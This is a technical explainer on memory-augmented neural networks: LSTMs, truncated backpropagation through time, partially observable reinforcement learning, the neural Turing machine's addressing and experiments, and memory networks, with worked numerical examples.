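# Neural networks with differentiable external memory, and what they cost to run in learning agents

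## Background: recurrent networks, training through time, and agents that see part of their world

A neural network with differentiable external memory stores information in a table of numbers, called the memory matrix, which is separate from the weights that training adjusts. The network reads and writes this table during a task, using operations smooth enough for gradient descent, the standard training method, to tune. The idea took its present form in 2014 with the neural Turing machine, and researchers have since used it in agents that learn by trial and error. The table can hold far more than the network's own internal state, but reading it, writing to it and especially training through it take time and storage, both of which grow with the length of the task.

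The example here is the Passive T-Maze, which Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) built in lengths up to 1,500 steps for *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* An agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, starts at one end of a corridor. At step 1 it sees a sign that shows which of two side arms holds a prize. It then walks past blank walls and, in a 1,000-step version, has to choose an arm at step 1,000. An agent that remembers the sign can score 1.0 every time, while an agent without memory can only guess and scores 0.5 on average.

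### The hidden state and the LSTM

An ordinary network maps an input to an output and retains nothing afterwards. A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015), in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, give the simplest version:

$$h_t = \sigma(U x_t + V h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $U$ and $V$ are tables of trained weights, $b$ is a vector of trained offsets, and $\sigma$ maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1. The weights stay the same from step to step, so this network could keep the sign only in its hidden state, which changes at every step.

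Keeping it there for 999 steps is hard. If a single hidden unit feeds back into itself with weight $v$, and we ignore the squashing function, the influence of the first input on the last state is proportional to $v^{999}$. That is about 0.00004 when $v = 0.99$ and about 20,000 when $v = 1.01$. The training signal travels the same path backwards, so it shrinks or grows by the same factor. Researchers call this problem vanishing and exploding gradients.

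Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, fixed the feedback weight at exactly one. Their network, the LSTM, has a second vector $s_t$, the internal state, and small trained gates that control what enters and leaves it. In the modern form:

$$s_t = f_t \odot s_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(s_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The vector $g_t$ holds candidate content, and the input gate $i_t$, forget gate $f_t$ (added in 2000) and output gate $o_t$ all have entries between 0 and 1. If a unit's forget gate stays at 1 and its input gate at 0, its content passes unchanged through any number of steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that the LSTM could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

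The LSTM's weakness is that doubling its memory quadruples the number of recurrent weights. The network computes each of the four vectors $g$, $i$, $f$ and $o$ from the whole previous hidden state, so an LSTM layer with $H$ units needs four $H \times H$ matrices of recurrent weights.

### A table beside the network

A memory matrix breaks that link. It has $N$ rows, called locations, each holding a vector of $W$ numbers. A neural network called the controller takes the input, issues read and write commands, and produces the output. To look something up, the controller emits a key of $W$ numbers, and a fixed formula compares the key with every location. The size of the key does not depend on $N$, so adding locations requires no extra weights.

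*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) drew this contrast with the LSTM. In one of its copying experiments, the table had 128 locations of 20 numbers each, or 2,560 numbers in all, and the network had 17,162 trained weights. A single LSTM layer with 2,560 numbers of internal state would have over 26 million recurrent weights. The comparison somewhat favors the table, because an LSTM can transform everything it holds at each step, while a location stays the same until a write changes it. Searching the locations also takes time, even though they need no weights.

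A conventional computer fetches one row by its number. Gradient descent cannot train such a choice, since a slight nudge to the address either changes nothing or jumps to a different row, and there is no slope to follow. Softmax attention replaces the choice with a weighted average. Each location $i$ gets a similarity score $c(i)$, for instance the cosine of the angle between the key and the location's vector $M(i)$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for unrelated vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into a weighting, a list of $N$ positive numbers that sum to one, and the read returns the average $m$:

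$$w(i) = \frac{e^{\beta c(i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta c(j)}}, \qquad m = \sum_i w(i)\, M(i)$$

The controller also sets $\beta$, which determines how sharply the weighting favours the best match. Suppose one location out of 1,000 matches perfectly and the rest score 0. At $\beta = 1$ the match gets 0.3% of the weight, so nearly all of the result comes from the other locations. At $\beta = 10$ the match gets about 96%. Every location contributes at least a little to the result, so the training signal reaches all of them, but the computation also has to process all of them.

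External memory and smooth operations on it both predate 2014. Giles, Sun and colleagues (1989), in *Higher Order Recurrent Networks and Grammatical Inference*, connected a recurrent network to an external stack. Das, Giles and Sun (1992), in *Learning Context-free Grammars*, trained a network of this kind on small formal languages such as matched parentheses. Their network could push and pop fractions of a symbol. Suppose the stack holds, from top to bottom, 0.4 of *a*, 0.5 of *b* and 0.8 of *c*. Pushing 0.6 of *c* and then popping 0.9 leaves 0.1 of *a* on top. A read takes the top 1.0 of the stack, which is now 0.1 of *a*, 0.5 of *b* and 0.4 of *c*. The amounts vary continuously, so gradient descent can adjust the pushes and pops.

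Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, stored memory in the weights of a second network. A first network, trained slowly, outputs changes to these "fast weights" at every step. *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992) also presents this method. In one experiment, the two networks learned within 6,000 time steps to recall which of three slots a car had been parked in, despite random distracting inputs in between. Schmidhuber concluded that his system belongs to a wider class of systems that use one differentiable function to change a memory structure and another to retrieve from it. Most of the designs since 2014 fit that description.

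### Training through time

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Gradient descent finds the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes these slopes with the chain rule, working backwards from the output. For a weight on the connection from unit $j$ to unit $k$, the slope is the error signal at $k$ multiplied by the value that unit $j$ had on the forward run. Training takes so much storage because the backward run needs these forward values, which the computer has to keep or compute again.

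Backpropagation through time treats a recurrent network that has run for $T$ steps as one network with $T$ layers, all using the same weights. Elelimy, White and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the gradient as follows. The weights affect $h_t$ directly, through the computation at step $t$, and indirectly, through $h_{t-1}$. Write $D_t$ for the direct effect, $C_t$ for the sensitivity of $h_t$ to $h_{t-1}$, and $J_t$ for the total effect. Then $J_t = D_t + C_t J_{t-1}$, and repeated substitution gives

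$$J_t = D_t + C_t D_{t-1} + C_t C_{t-1} D_{t-2} + \dots + C_t C_{t-1} \cdots C_2 D_1$$

(assuming that the starting state does not depend on the weights). In the corridor, learning to use the sign depends on the last term, which connects the outcome at step 1,000 to what the network did with the sign at step 1. Multiplying the term's 999 factors can make the gradient vanish or explode. Computing the term also requires the internal values from all 1,000 steps.

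Recomputation can save some of that storage without changing the gradient. *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation Through Time* (Gruslys, Munos and colleagues, 2016) describes the extreme case, in which the computer keeps only the inputs and the initial state and reruns the network from the start whenever it needs an intermediate value. A 1,000-step sequence then takes 500,500 forward steps instead of 1,000. The paper's own algorithm instead chooses which states to keep, which cuts storage by 95% on 1,000-step sequences and takes about a third more time.

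The more common way to save resources is truncated backpropagation through time, which approximates the gradient by keeping only the terms from the last $\tau$ steps, the gradient window. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the current standard for recurrent networks in reinforcement learning, and notes that the designer has to fix the window's length in advance. The gradient stops at the edge of the window, but the hidden state carries across it. A network with a window of 100 steps might therefore still carry the sign to step 1,000, perhaps by using something it learned on shorter gaps, but no gradient from success at step 1,000 reaches the step that stored the sign.

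The resulting error is a bias, so more data does not average it away. *Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models* (2026) traces it to the sensitivities that the method discards at each window boundary. Aicher, Foti and Fox (2019), in *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias*, warn that training will not converge if the window is too short and converges slowly if it is too long. They adjust the window to hold the bias to a chosen level, which works when the gradient terms shrink geometrically with distance. The corridor fits that condition poorly because its most distant gradient term is the one that matters.

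Farr, Reddi and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, measured how much a one-step window hurts performance. Their agents saw a binary cue, then uninformative observations, and earned a reward for reproducing the cue $L$ steps later. All the agents with the one-step window fell to nearly zero return once $L$ passed 16. The researchers also trained the recurrent network from one of these agents with exact recurrent gradients, and its return stayed near the maximum up to $L = 48$ before degrading. The architecture was the same, so the gradient accounts for the difference.

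The exact version, called real-time recurrent learning, carries $J_t$ forward from step to step without storing the past. For a general recurrent network, it takes on the order of $H^4$ operations per step, or about 268 million for 128 units. Farr and colleagues could use it only because each unit in their recurrent layer feeds back to itself alone.

### Agents that see part of their world

Nobody tells the corridor agent the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ at each step, chooses an action $a_t$ and gets a reward $r_t$. One run of $T$ steps is an episode, and the return $R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$ is the total reward from step $t$ onwards. (Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor.)

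An environment is partially observable when the current observation leaves out something the agent needs to act well. At the end of the corridor, for example, the agent sees the same thing whichever way the sign pointed. The simplest remedy is to stack the last few observations, but *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) points out that this captures nothing from before the stack begins. Keeping the complete history would leave nothing out, but Elelimy and colleagues reject this for agents that learn as they act, because storage and computation would grow with every step. They instead compress the history into a fixed-size state, which a recurrent network updates as each observation arrives.

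The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in the current state, and the agent draws its action at random from those probabilities. Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, state the basic policy-gradient rule for changing the weights $\theta$:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_t R_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

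The gradient on the right points in the direction that makes the chosen action more probable, and the return sets the size of the step, so actions followed by high returns become more likely. Practical versions use the difference between the return and a prediction of it, which makes the updates less noisy.

Since $h_t$ depends on earlier steps, each term of this sum extends back through time, but the gradient window truncates it. With a window of 100 steps, a lucky turn at step 1,000 reinforces the turn and the processing just before it, but not the storing of the sign. Wayne and colleagues observe that agents can struggle to learn at all when the window is shorter than the time they must hold information. With an external memory, a read at step 1,000 can directly fetch a row written at step 1, which avoids the long chain of factors, but the problem remains because the write is still outside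 the window.

Truncation is only part of the difficulty. Ni and colleagues gave their agents the full episode as context, but their LSTM agents still began to fail at 250 steps, scoring below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is far short of the 1,000 steps that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported, probably because rewards from trial and error are a much noisier training signal than correct answers. Agents with transformers, which apply softmax attention to stored vectors of past steps, solved the task at all lengths up to 1,500 steps.

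Ni and colleagues then moved the sign one step behind the starting point, so the agent had to go the wrong way first to read it. Both kinds of agent failed at 250 steps. The transformer had already remembered information for that long, so Ni and colleagues blame credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action earned a later reward. A bigger memory alone does not solve this problem.

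### Four kinds of cost

"Cost" can mean four different quantities here, and a design can improve one of them while it makes another worse. The LSTM gives a baseline for each:

- Time per step is the computation between one observation and the next action. In an LSTM layer the recurrent weights take about $4H^2$ multiplications, at step 10 and at step 1,000 alike.
- Time per episode is the total over all $T$ steps. For an LSTM it is proportional to $T$. It grows faster than that if each step takes longer than the one before.
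- Storage while training is what the backward run needs. For an LSTM it is a fixed amount per step, multiplied by the gradient window, or by $T$ if there is no cut.
- Storage while acting is what the agent must hold to choose its next action. An LSTM layer holds $2H$ numbers however long the episode has lasted.

The recomputation method of Gruslys and colleagues and the use of a gradient window both reduce storage during training, but recomputation makes each training run longer and a gradient window limits what the agent can learn. Neither changes what a trained agent has to store while it acts.

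## 2014: the neural Turing machine

Graves and colleagues named their design after the Turing machine, an idealised computer from 1936 in which a head moves along a tape and reads or writes one cell at a time. The neural Turing machine (NTM) replaces the tape with a memory matrix and the fixed table of rules with a trained controller. The controller can be an LSTM or a feedforward network, which has no hidden state of its own.

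At each step, the controller receives the current input and the vector the NTM read from memory at the previous step. It outputs the settings for its heads, each of which performs one read or one write. If each location holds 20 numbers and a head can move at most one location at a time, a read head needs 26 settings and a write head needs 66, however many locations there are.

### Reading and writing

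A read head returns the average of all the locations under its weighting $w_t$, as in the softmax lookup described earlier.

A write first erases and then adds, a scheme that Graves and colleagues adapted from the LSTM's forget and input gates. The write head emits an erase vector $e_t$, whose $W$ entries lie between 0 and 1, and an add vector $v_t$, also of length $W$. Each location changes in proportion to its weight:

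$$\tilde M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i) \odot \big(1 - w_t(i)\, e_t\big), \qquad M_t(i) = \tilde M_t(i) + w_t(i)\, v_t$$

Suppose a location holds (0.8, −0.3), and the task requires replacing the first number with 0.5 and keeping the second. The right settings are $e = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.5, 0)$. With a weight of 0.9, the location ends up at (0.53, −0.3), because it keeps a tenth of the old value and adds nine tenths of the new one. A neighbouring location with the same contents and a weight of 0.1 changes to (0.77, −0.3). An unfocused write therefore leaves old content in the target location and alters locations that should have stayed the same.

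Over a long episode, small amounts of erasure add up. In the corridor task, the row that stores the sign keeps a fraction $1 - w_t(i)\,e_t$ of its content at each step. If the product $w_t(i)\,e_t$ is 0.01, then after 999 steps only 0.00004 of the content remains, exactly as in a recurrent unit with a feedback weight of 0.99. The controller can prevent this by parking the write head on another row or by keeping the erase and add vectors near zero, but it has to learn to do so, since the NTM has no switch that turns writing off. (Some of the fixed-size memories of the 2020s erase more selectively, removing only what the new item's key would have retrieved.)

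### Choosing the locations

The weighting starts from content-based addressing. The head emits a key and a key strength $\beta_t$, and a softmax over the cosine similarities between the key and each memory row, scaled by $\beta_t$, gives a content weighting $w^c_t$. This works well when the controller already has part of the item it needs, but less well for a procedure such as "multiply $x$ by $y$", where the variables can hold any values and the program has to find them by their location. Graves and colleagues acknowledged that content lookup is in principle the more general method, because a row could store its own address as part of its content. In their experiments, however, some forms of generalisation depended on built-in movement between neighbouring rows.

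To allow such movement, an interpolation gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1 mixes the new content weighting with the head's previous weighting:

$$w^g_t = g_t\, w^c_t + (1 - g_t)\, w_{t-1}$$

The head then shifts the result. It emits a shift weighting $s_t$, which divides a total of one among the allowed moves, for example one row back, no move and one row forward. (The letters $g$ and $s$ have nothing to do with the LSTM's here.) The shift is a circular convolution, in which row numbers wrap around from the last row to the first:

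$$\tilde w_t(i) = \sum_j w^g_t(j)\, s_t(i - j)$$

Unless the shift weighting puts everything on one move, this spreads the focus over several rows. The head therefore emits a last number, $\gamma_t \ge 1$, which sharpens the weighting again:

$$w_t(i) = \tilde w_t(i)^{\gamma_t} / Z_t, \qquad Z_t = \sum_k \tilde w_t(k)^{\gamma_t}$$

Dividing by $Z_t$ makes the weights sum to one.

The following table shows an example with four memory locations and the gate at 1. The shift weighting is 0.1 for a move back, 0.8 for staying put and 0.1 for a move forward, and it acts on the content weighting for $\beta = 10$.

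| Quantity | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the key | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Content weighting, $\beta = 1$ | 0.427 | 0.259 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Content weighting, $\beta = 10$ | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| After the shift | 0.795 | 0.105 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| After sharpening, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

A read would return mostly the contents of the wrong rows at $\beta = 1$, but it returns almost exactly the matching row at $\beta = 10$. The shift then spreads a fifth of the weight to the two neighbouring rows, and sharpening recovers it.

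Sharpening matters more as the number of steps grows. If a head starts with all its weight on one of the four rows and applies this shift ten times without sharpening, that row's weight falls to 0.31, barely above the 0.25 of a head with no focus. With $\gamma = 3$ at every step, it stays at about 0.996. But sharpening can only favor the row that already has the largest weight, so it makes the error worse if that is the wrong row. Two rows with equal weights remain equal however large $\gamma$ is.

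The gate and the shift together give a head three ways to move. With the gate at 1 and no shift, it jumps to the best match for its key. With the gate at 1 and a shift of one, it lands on the row after the match, which is useful when the key identifies the start of a block of data. With the gate at 0, the key has no effect and the head steps from its previous position. These steps can only follow the fixed order of the rows. *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Soft and Hard Addressing Schemes* (Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues, 2016) addressed this limitation by giving each row a learned address vector.

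### Why gradients flow, and why every row takes part

Each of these formulas is smooth, so the chain rule gives a slope for every setting. A slight increase in the weight on location $i$ moves the read vector in the direction of $M_t(i)$, and a slight change in the content of location $i$ changes the read vector by $w_t(i)$ times as much. For content lookup, the slope of a location's weight with respect to its own similarity score is $\beta\, w(i)\,(1 - w(i))$. At location 3 in the example, that is 0.13 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.00045 when $\beta = 10$. A sharp weighting makes reads accurate but makes the training signal for the other rows about 300 times weaker, so a head that has settled on the wrong row gets little information about the right one.

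The same calculation shows how memory helps gradients pass back through many time steps. Suppose the write head stores the sign in row $i$ at step 1 and a read head retrieves it at step 1,000. Along this route, the slope of the read vector with respect to the add vector is the write weight, times the read weight, times the product of the factors $1 - w_t(i)\,e_t$ for the steps in between. If the write head doesn't write to the row during those steps, all the factors are close to one and the gradient neither vanishes nor explodes.

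The drawback is that every write, like every lookup, involves all $N$ locations. As Olah and Carter write in *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), "every step, they read and write everywhere, just to different extents." They point out that computation therefore grows in proportion to the size of the memory, so researchers soon looked for ways to access only a few rows.

### The five experiments of 2014

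Graves and colleagues compared three networks on five synthetic tasks: an NTM with a feedforward controller, an NTM with an LSTM controller, and a plain LSTM with three layers. All of them learned from correct answers, not from rewards, and started each sequence with their state reset. Every NTM had 128 locations of 20 numbers. The trained weights were distributed as follows:

| Task | NTM, feedforward controller | NTM, LSTM controller | Plain LSTM |
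|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 17,162 | 67,561 | 1,352,969 |
| Repeat copy | 16,712 | 66,111 | 5,312,007 |
| Associative recall | 146,845 | 70,330 | 1,344,518 |
| Dynamic N-grams | 14,656 | 61,749 | 331,905 |
| Priority sort | 508,305 | 269,038 | 384,424 |

On the first four tasks the LSTM had at least twice as many weights as either NTM, and usually far more, so a shortage of weights does not explain its poorer results.

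In the copy task, the network received a sequence of random eight-bit vectors followed by an end marker, then had to reproduce the sequence with no further input. Training sequences had 1 to 20 vectors. Both NTMs learned much faster than the LSTM and reached a lower error. When tested on longer sequences, the NTM copied 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes, whereas the LSTM deteriorated quickly beyond 20. As the sequences grew longer, the part that the LSTM copied correctly became shorter.

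Graves and colleagues then looked at where the heads had pointed. The weightings were sharp, and the read head visited the same rows as the write head, in the same order. They summarised the procedure as a short program:

1. Move the head to a start location.
2. Until the end marker arrives, write each input vector at the head's location and move the head forward one row.
3. Return the head to the start location.
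4. At each remaining step, read the row at the head's location, output it and move forward one row.

The head uses content lookup to jump back to the start and shifts to make its other moves. The program doesn't depend on the length of the sequence, so it still works when the sequence grows from 20 vectors to 50. It is limited by the size of the table, because after 128 rows the head wraps around and overwrites the beginning.

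When copying 120 vectors, the NTM made a few more small mistakes and one large one. It output one vector twice, which pushed every later vector back one place. Most of the copied vectors were still correct, but nearly every position after the duplicate counted as wrong. A program that finds each row by stepping from the previous one cannot recover from a missed step.

That failure turned out to be specific to the trained network rather than inherent in the design. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, retrained the original architecture with the same memory size and training lengths. He tested only on sequences in which exactly half the bits were ones, and excluded such sequences from training so that the two sets would not overlap. Of 10,000 test sequences of length 120, only 36 had an error, always in a single bit, and none of the copies was shifted. *NTM-Lasagne*,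 a software library from the French company Snips, included an NTM that was trained on sequences of at most 5 vectors and copied sequences of up to 120 with an error below one bit per sequence.

**Repeat copy.** The network also received a number and had to output the sequence that many times, followed by an end marker. Training sequences had 1 to 10 vectors and were repeated 1 to 10 times. The NTM learned faster, but both networks eventually solved the training task perfectly. When Graves and colleagues doubled either the sequence length or the number of repeats, the LSTM failed in both cases. The NTM handled the longer sequences almost perfectly. With more repeats, it still copied fairly accurately but no longer tracked their number, and it emitted the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh.

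Graves and colleagues blamed the way they had encoded the count. They had given it to the network as a single number, scaled to suit the range from one to ten, so the network could not be expected to handle values outside that range correctly. Snips agreed and replaced the number with a string of repeated flags, one per copy. Aleš's retrained network, however, made at least one error on 4,418 of 10,000 sequences when copying 10 vectors 20 times, but on only 104 when copying 20 vectors 20 times. The count was 20 in both cases, outside the training range, so something other than its size must have contributed to the errors.

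In the associative recall task, the network received a list of items, each made of three six-bit vectors, and then one of the items again as a query. It had to output the item that had followed the query in the list. Trained on lists of 2 to 6 items, the NTM reached almost zero error within about 30,000 episodes, while the LSTM had not reached zero after a million. The NTM with a feedforward controller learned faster than the one with an LSTM controller. It was also nearly perfect on lists of 12 items and averaged less than one bit of error per sequence on lists of 15.

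The solution combined both kinds of addressing. At each marker between items, the controller wrote a compressed summary of the item that had just ended. When the query came, the controller computed the same summary, used it as a key to find the matching row, and shifted by one to reach the first vector of the next item. The network learned during training to use the spare steps between items this way.

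**Dynamic N-grams.** This task tested whether the network could use memory to keep statistics. For each sequence, the researchers drew a new random table of 32 probabilities, one for each possible history of five bits, and generated 200 bits from it. The network had to predict each next bit. The best possible prediction comes from counting: if $N_1$ ones and $N_0$ zeros have followed the current history so far, the probability of a one is

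$$\frac{N_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N_1 + N_0 + 1}$$

If a history has occurred three times and a one followed twice, the best prediction is 2.5/4, or 0.625. The NTM had a small but significant advantage over the LSTM but never quite reached the optimum. When a history recurred, the read head returned to the row it had used before, and the write head updated that row one step later, which suggests that the rows served as counters. The controller seems to have made one of its bad predictions because it looked up the row for 01111 when the history was 01101. Content lookup works by similarity, so similar histories are easy to confuse.

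In the priority sort task, the network received 20 random vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and had to output the 16 with the highest priorities in order. Both NTMs did substantially better than the LSTM. Graves and colleagues chose 16 because they wondered whether the network would learn heap sort, a standard method that arranges items in a tree. The network seems to have learned a simpler method. The write position was close to a linear function of the priority, so the controller placed each vector roughly where it belonged and then read the rows in order. This works well when the priorities are spread evenly over a known range, as they were here, but the result gives no reason to expect success when they cluster tightly.

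The feedforward controller needed eight read heads and eight write heads for its best result on this task. A controller with one read head and no hidden state reads only one stored vector per step, so it cannot compare two. An LSTM controller can hold an earlier vector in its hidden state.

All five tasks are small, and a programmer could solve each in a few lines of code. Olah and Carter remarked that conventional methods for generating programs automatically would easily beat these networks, and that the NTM could not yet add or multiply. The lasting result was that gradient descent, given only inputs and correct outputs, could find procedures that still worked on sequences several times longer than those in the training data.

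### Difficulties in training

Graves and colleagues did not release their code, and other groups found the NTM hard to reproduce. Zhang, Yu and Zhou (2015), in *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines*, ran each model at least five times on copy and associative recall. The NTM often but not always converged with a small memory. It converged less reliably with a large one, and only rarely on associative recall. Even late in training, the error sometimes jumped to very high values.

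Unstable optimisation seems to explain these jumps better than overfitting, which was Zhang and colleagues' interpretation. Overfitting means that a network memorises its training examples, but every training step drew new random sequences, so there was no fixed set to memorise. Their remedy is also consistent with instability: they added a second table that held a running mixture of the first table's contents and let the read head use only the second, so a single bad write had less effect. This version produced far fewer jumps and converged more often on associative recall, although on copy the original NTM converged about 500 training steps sooner when it did converge.

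Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, examined seven public implementations. Three had reports of gradients sometimes becoming "not a number", the marker for an undefined result, which ends the training run. The 2014 paper also left several choices open, including the memory's initial contents. Collier and Beel compared the three options they found in the public code: setting every entry to 0.000001, learning the initial contents by gradient descent, and drawing them at random with a standard deviation of 0.5. They trained ten networks for each combination of option and task and compared the median learning curves.

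| Task | Constant start compared with learned start | Constant start compared with random start |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3.5 times faster | Random start did not solve the task in the time allowed |
| Repeat copy | 1.43 times faster | 1.35 times faster |
| Associative recall | 1.15 times faster | 5.3 times faster |

The constant start won on every task, yet five of the seven public implementations used the random one. Collier and Beel established the effect without isolating its cause, but the addressing formulas suggest one. Random contents are about as large as real data, so an empty row can match a key by accident, and the controller has to erase the noise before it can store anything cleanly. With a constant start, all the empty rows look the same to every key. The constant is also so small that the first write determines almost all of a row's direction, which is what cosine similarity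 measures. (A start at exactly zero would leave the cosine undefined.)

With the constant start, the NTM trained stably and learned about as fast as Graves and colleagues had reported. It solved the copy task four to five times faster than an LSTM and repeat copy 1.44 times faster. It also solved associative recall, which the LSTM failed to solve in the time allowed.

Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, trace the undefined results to the sharpening formula. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over 128 rows and sets $\gamma$ to 22. Each weight becomes $(1/128)^{22}$, or $2^{-154}$, which is smaller than the smallest positive number standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent. All 128 weights round to zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. Collier and Beel had limited the controller's outputs to between −20 and 20, which keeps $\gamma$ below about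 21. Faria and Candido Junior instead compute the same formula with logarithms and subtract the largest logarithm from each before taking exponentials, so at least one term equals one and the sum cannot be zero.

With this correction, a constant start and every head beginning on the first row, Faria and Candido Junior tested the NTM on six tasks, including reversing a string, adding binary numbers and evaluating arithmetic expressions modulo 5. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 120 symbols. The networks wrote out intermediate steps where the task required them. For the test, the researchers also enlarged the NTM's memory from 96 to 256 locations without retraining, which is possible because no weight depends on $N$. On every task, the best of ten NTM runs achieved perfect accuracy. The best LSTM run on any task reached 14%, and the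 best transformer run 65%. The networks all had only around 200,000 to 300,000 weights, so the comparison has little bearing on large transformers.

Success still depended heavily on the random starting weights. Only 35% of the NTM runs generalised perfectly, although the average accuracy across all runs was 97%. Better arithmetic and initialisation had therefore stopped training runs from collapsing, but not from learning a procedure that was only almost right.

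In the same study, Faria and Candido Junior built a simplified NTM that has no content lookup and moves its heads only by shifts. It too solved all six tasks perfectly in its best runs, and did so in 55% of runs overall. Stepping from row to row was evidently enough for these tasks, which did not include associative recall, where the network has to find an item by its content. The higher success rate does not show that content lookup does harm, because they also changed the controller.

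Stepping through neighbouring rows has faults that better training cannot fix. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, identified three in their earlier design, the NTM. Nothing prevents blocks of stored data from overlapping. The NTM cannot mark a row as free for reuse, so a long sequence eventually fills the table. And when the write head jumps elsewhere, the read head can no longer recover the order of the writes before and after the jump. The NTM's successor, the differentiable neural computer, allocates free rows and records the order of writes.

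## 2014–2016: memory networks and other memories searched by content alone

*Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014), which appeared shortly before the NTM paper, describes a network that puts each incoming sentence into the next empty row and never changes it afterwards, so the network learns only how to search the memory. It has no equivalent of the NTM's write head, which moves around the table and overwrites existing contents.

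In one story from "Memory Networks", Joe picks up some milk, travels to an office, leaves the milk and goes to a bathroom. The question is where the milk is now. No single sentence gives the answer, so the network searches the story twice. The first search should find the sentence in which Joe leaves the milk. The second uses both the question and that sentence, and should find the one in which he travels to the office. The network then scores every word in its vocabulary against the question and the two sentences, and outputs the highest-scoring word, "office".

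With $q$ for the question and $x_i$ for the sentence in row $i$, the two searches are

$$f_1 = \arg\max_i\, s(q, x_i), \qquad f_2 = \arg\max_i\, s([q, x_{f_1}], x_i)$$

where argmax picks the row with the highest score. To compute a score $s$, the network adds up trained vectors for the words on each side and takes the inner product of the two sums.

Gradient descent cannot train these hard choices from the answer alone. Weston and colleagues got around this with labels. Their training data marked the sentences that supported each answer, so each search had a correct output of its own. The loss for the first search, with $f_1$ now standing for the labelled sentence, is

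$$\sum_{j \neq f_1} \max\big(0,\; \mu - s(q, x_{f_1}) + s(q, x_j)\big)$$

A wrong sentence adds to this loss unless the right sentence outscores it by at least a margin $\mu$. If the margin is 0.1 and the right sentence scores 0.90, a wrong sentence that scores 0.85 adds 0.05 and one that scores 0.70 adds nothing.

On the hardest set of simulated stories, the network with two searches answered 99.9% of questions correctly, against 44.4% with one search and 29.0% for an LSTM. The LSTM was at a disadvantage because it learned from the answers without the labels. Both memory networks also received features that indicated which of two sentences was older. Without these features, the one-search network scored 18.5%, because the words alone are not enough to determine where Joe went last.

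A hard choice also makes it easier to skip most of the table. In a second experiment the memory held 14 million facts, compared with the NTM's 128 rows. Weston and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into 1,000 clusters of similar words and scored only the facts that shared a cluster with the question. This cut the candidates 80-fold, to 177,000, and lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.72 to 0.71.

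### End-to-end memory networks

Few real question-answering datasets label the sentences that support each answer. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) removed the need for these labels by replacing the argmax with a softmax.

Their network turns each sentence $x_i$ into two vectors. One trained matrix, $A$, produces the vector that the search compares with the question, and another, $C$, produces the vector that the read returns. Later papers call these the key $k_i$ and the value $v_i$. A third matrix turns the question into a query vector $u$. One round of reading, called a hop, then consists of

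$$w(i) = \frac{e^{u \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{u \cdot k_j}}, \qquad m = \sum_i w(i)\, v_i, \qquad u_{\text{new}} = u + m$$

The next hop searches the same sentences with the new query. After the last hop, a trained matrix and another softmax turn the query into a probability for each word in the vocabulary. Every operation is smooth, so the error in the answer can be used to train all the matrices, including those that determine which sentences are read.

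This example uses three facts and the question "Where is the milk?" In this example, each word has its own direction in the vector space, the query starts as 5 × *milk*, and training has produced the keys and values below.

| Fact | Key | Value | Weight, hop 1 | Weight, hop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John took the milk | *milk* | 5 × *John* − 5 × *milk* | 0.987 | 0.008 |
| John went to the hallway | *John* | 5 × *hallway* − 5 × *John* | 0.007 | 0.985 |
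| Mary went to the office | *Mary* | 5 × *office* − 5 × *Mary* | 0.007 | 0.007 |

At the first hop, the scores are 5, 0 and 0, so the read returns almost exactly the first value. Adding it to the query cancels *milk* and adds *John* at a strength of 4.90, so the answer after a single hop would be "John". The second hop therefore retrieves John's move, and the query ends up as 4.96 × *hallway*, with every other word below 0.1.

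If John had also visited a garden earlier in the story, both of his moves would have the key *John* and get equal weight. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore added a trained vector to each key and value that depends on how many sentences before the question it appears. On a story much like this one, their trained three-hop network behaved as expected. At the first two hops it put 0.88 and then 1.00 of its weight on the sentence in which John took the milk, and at the third it put 1.00 on his move to the hallway.

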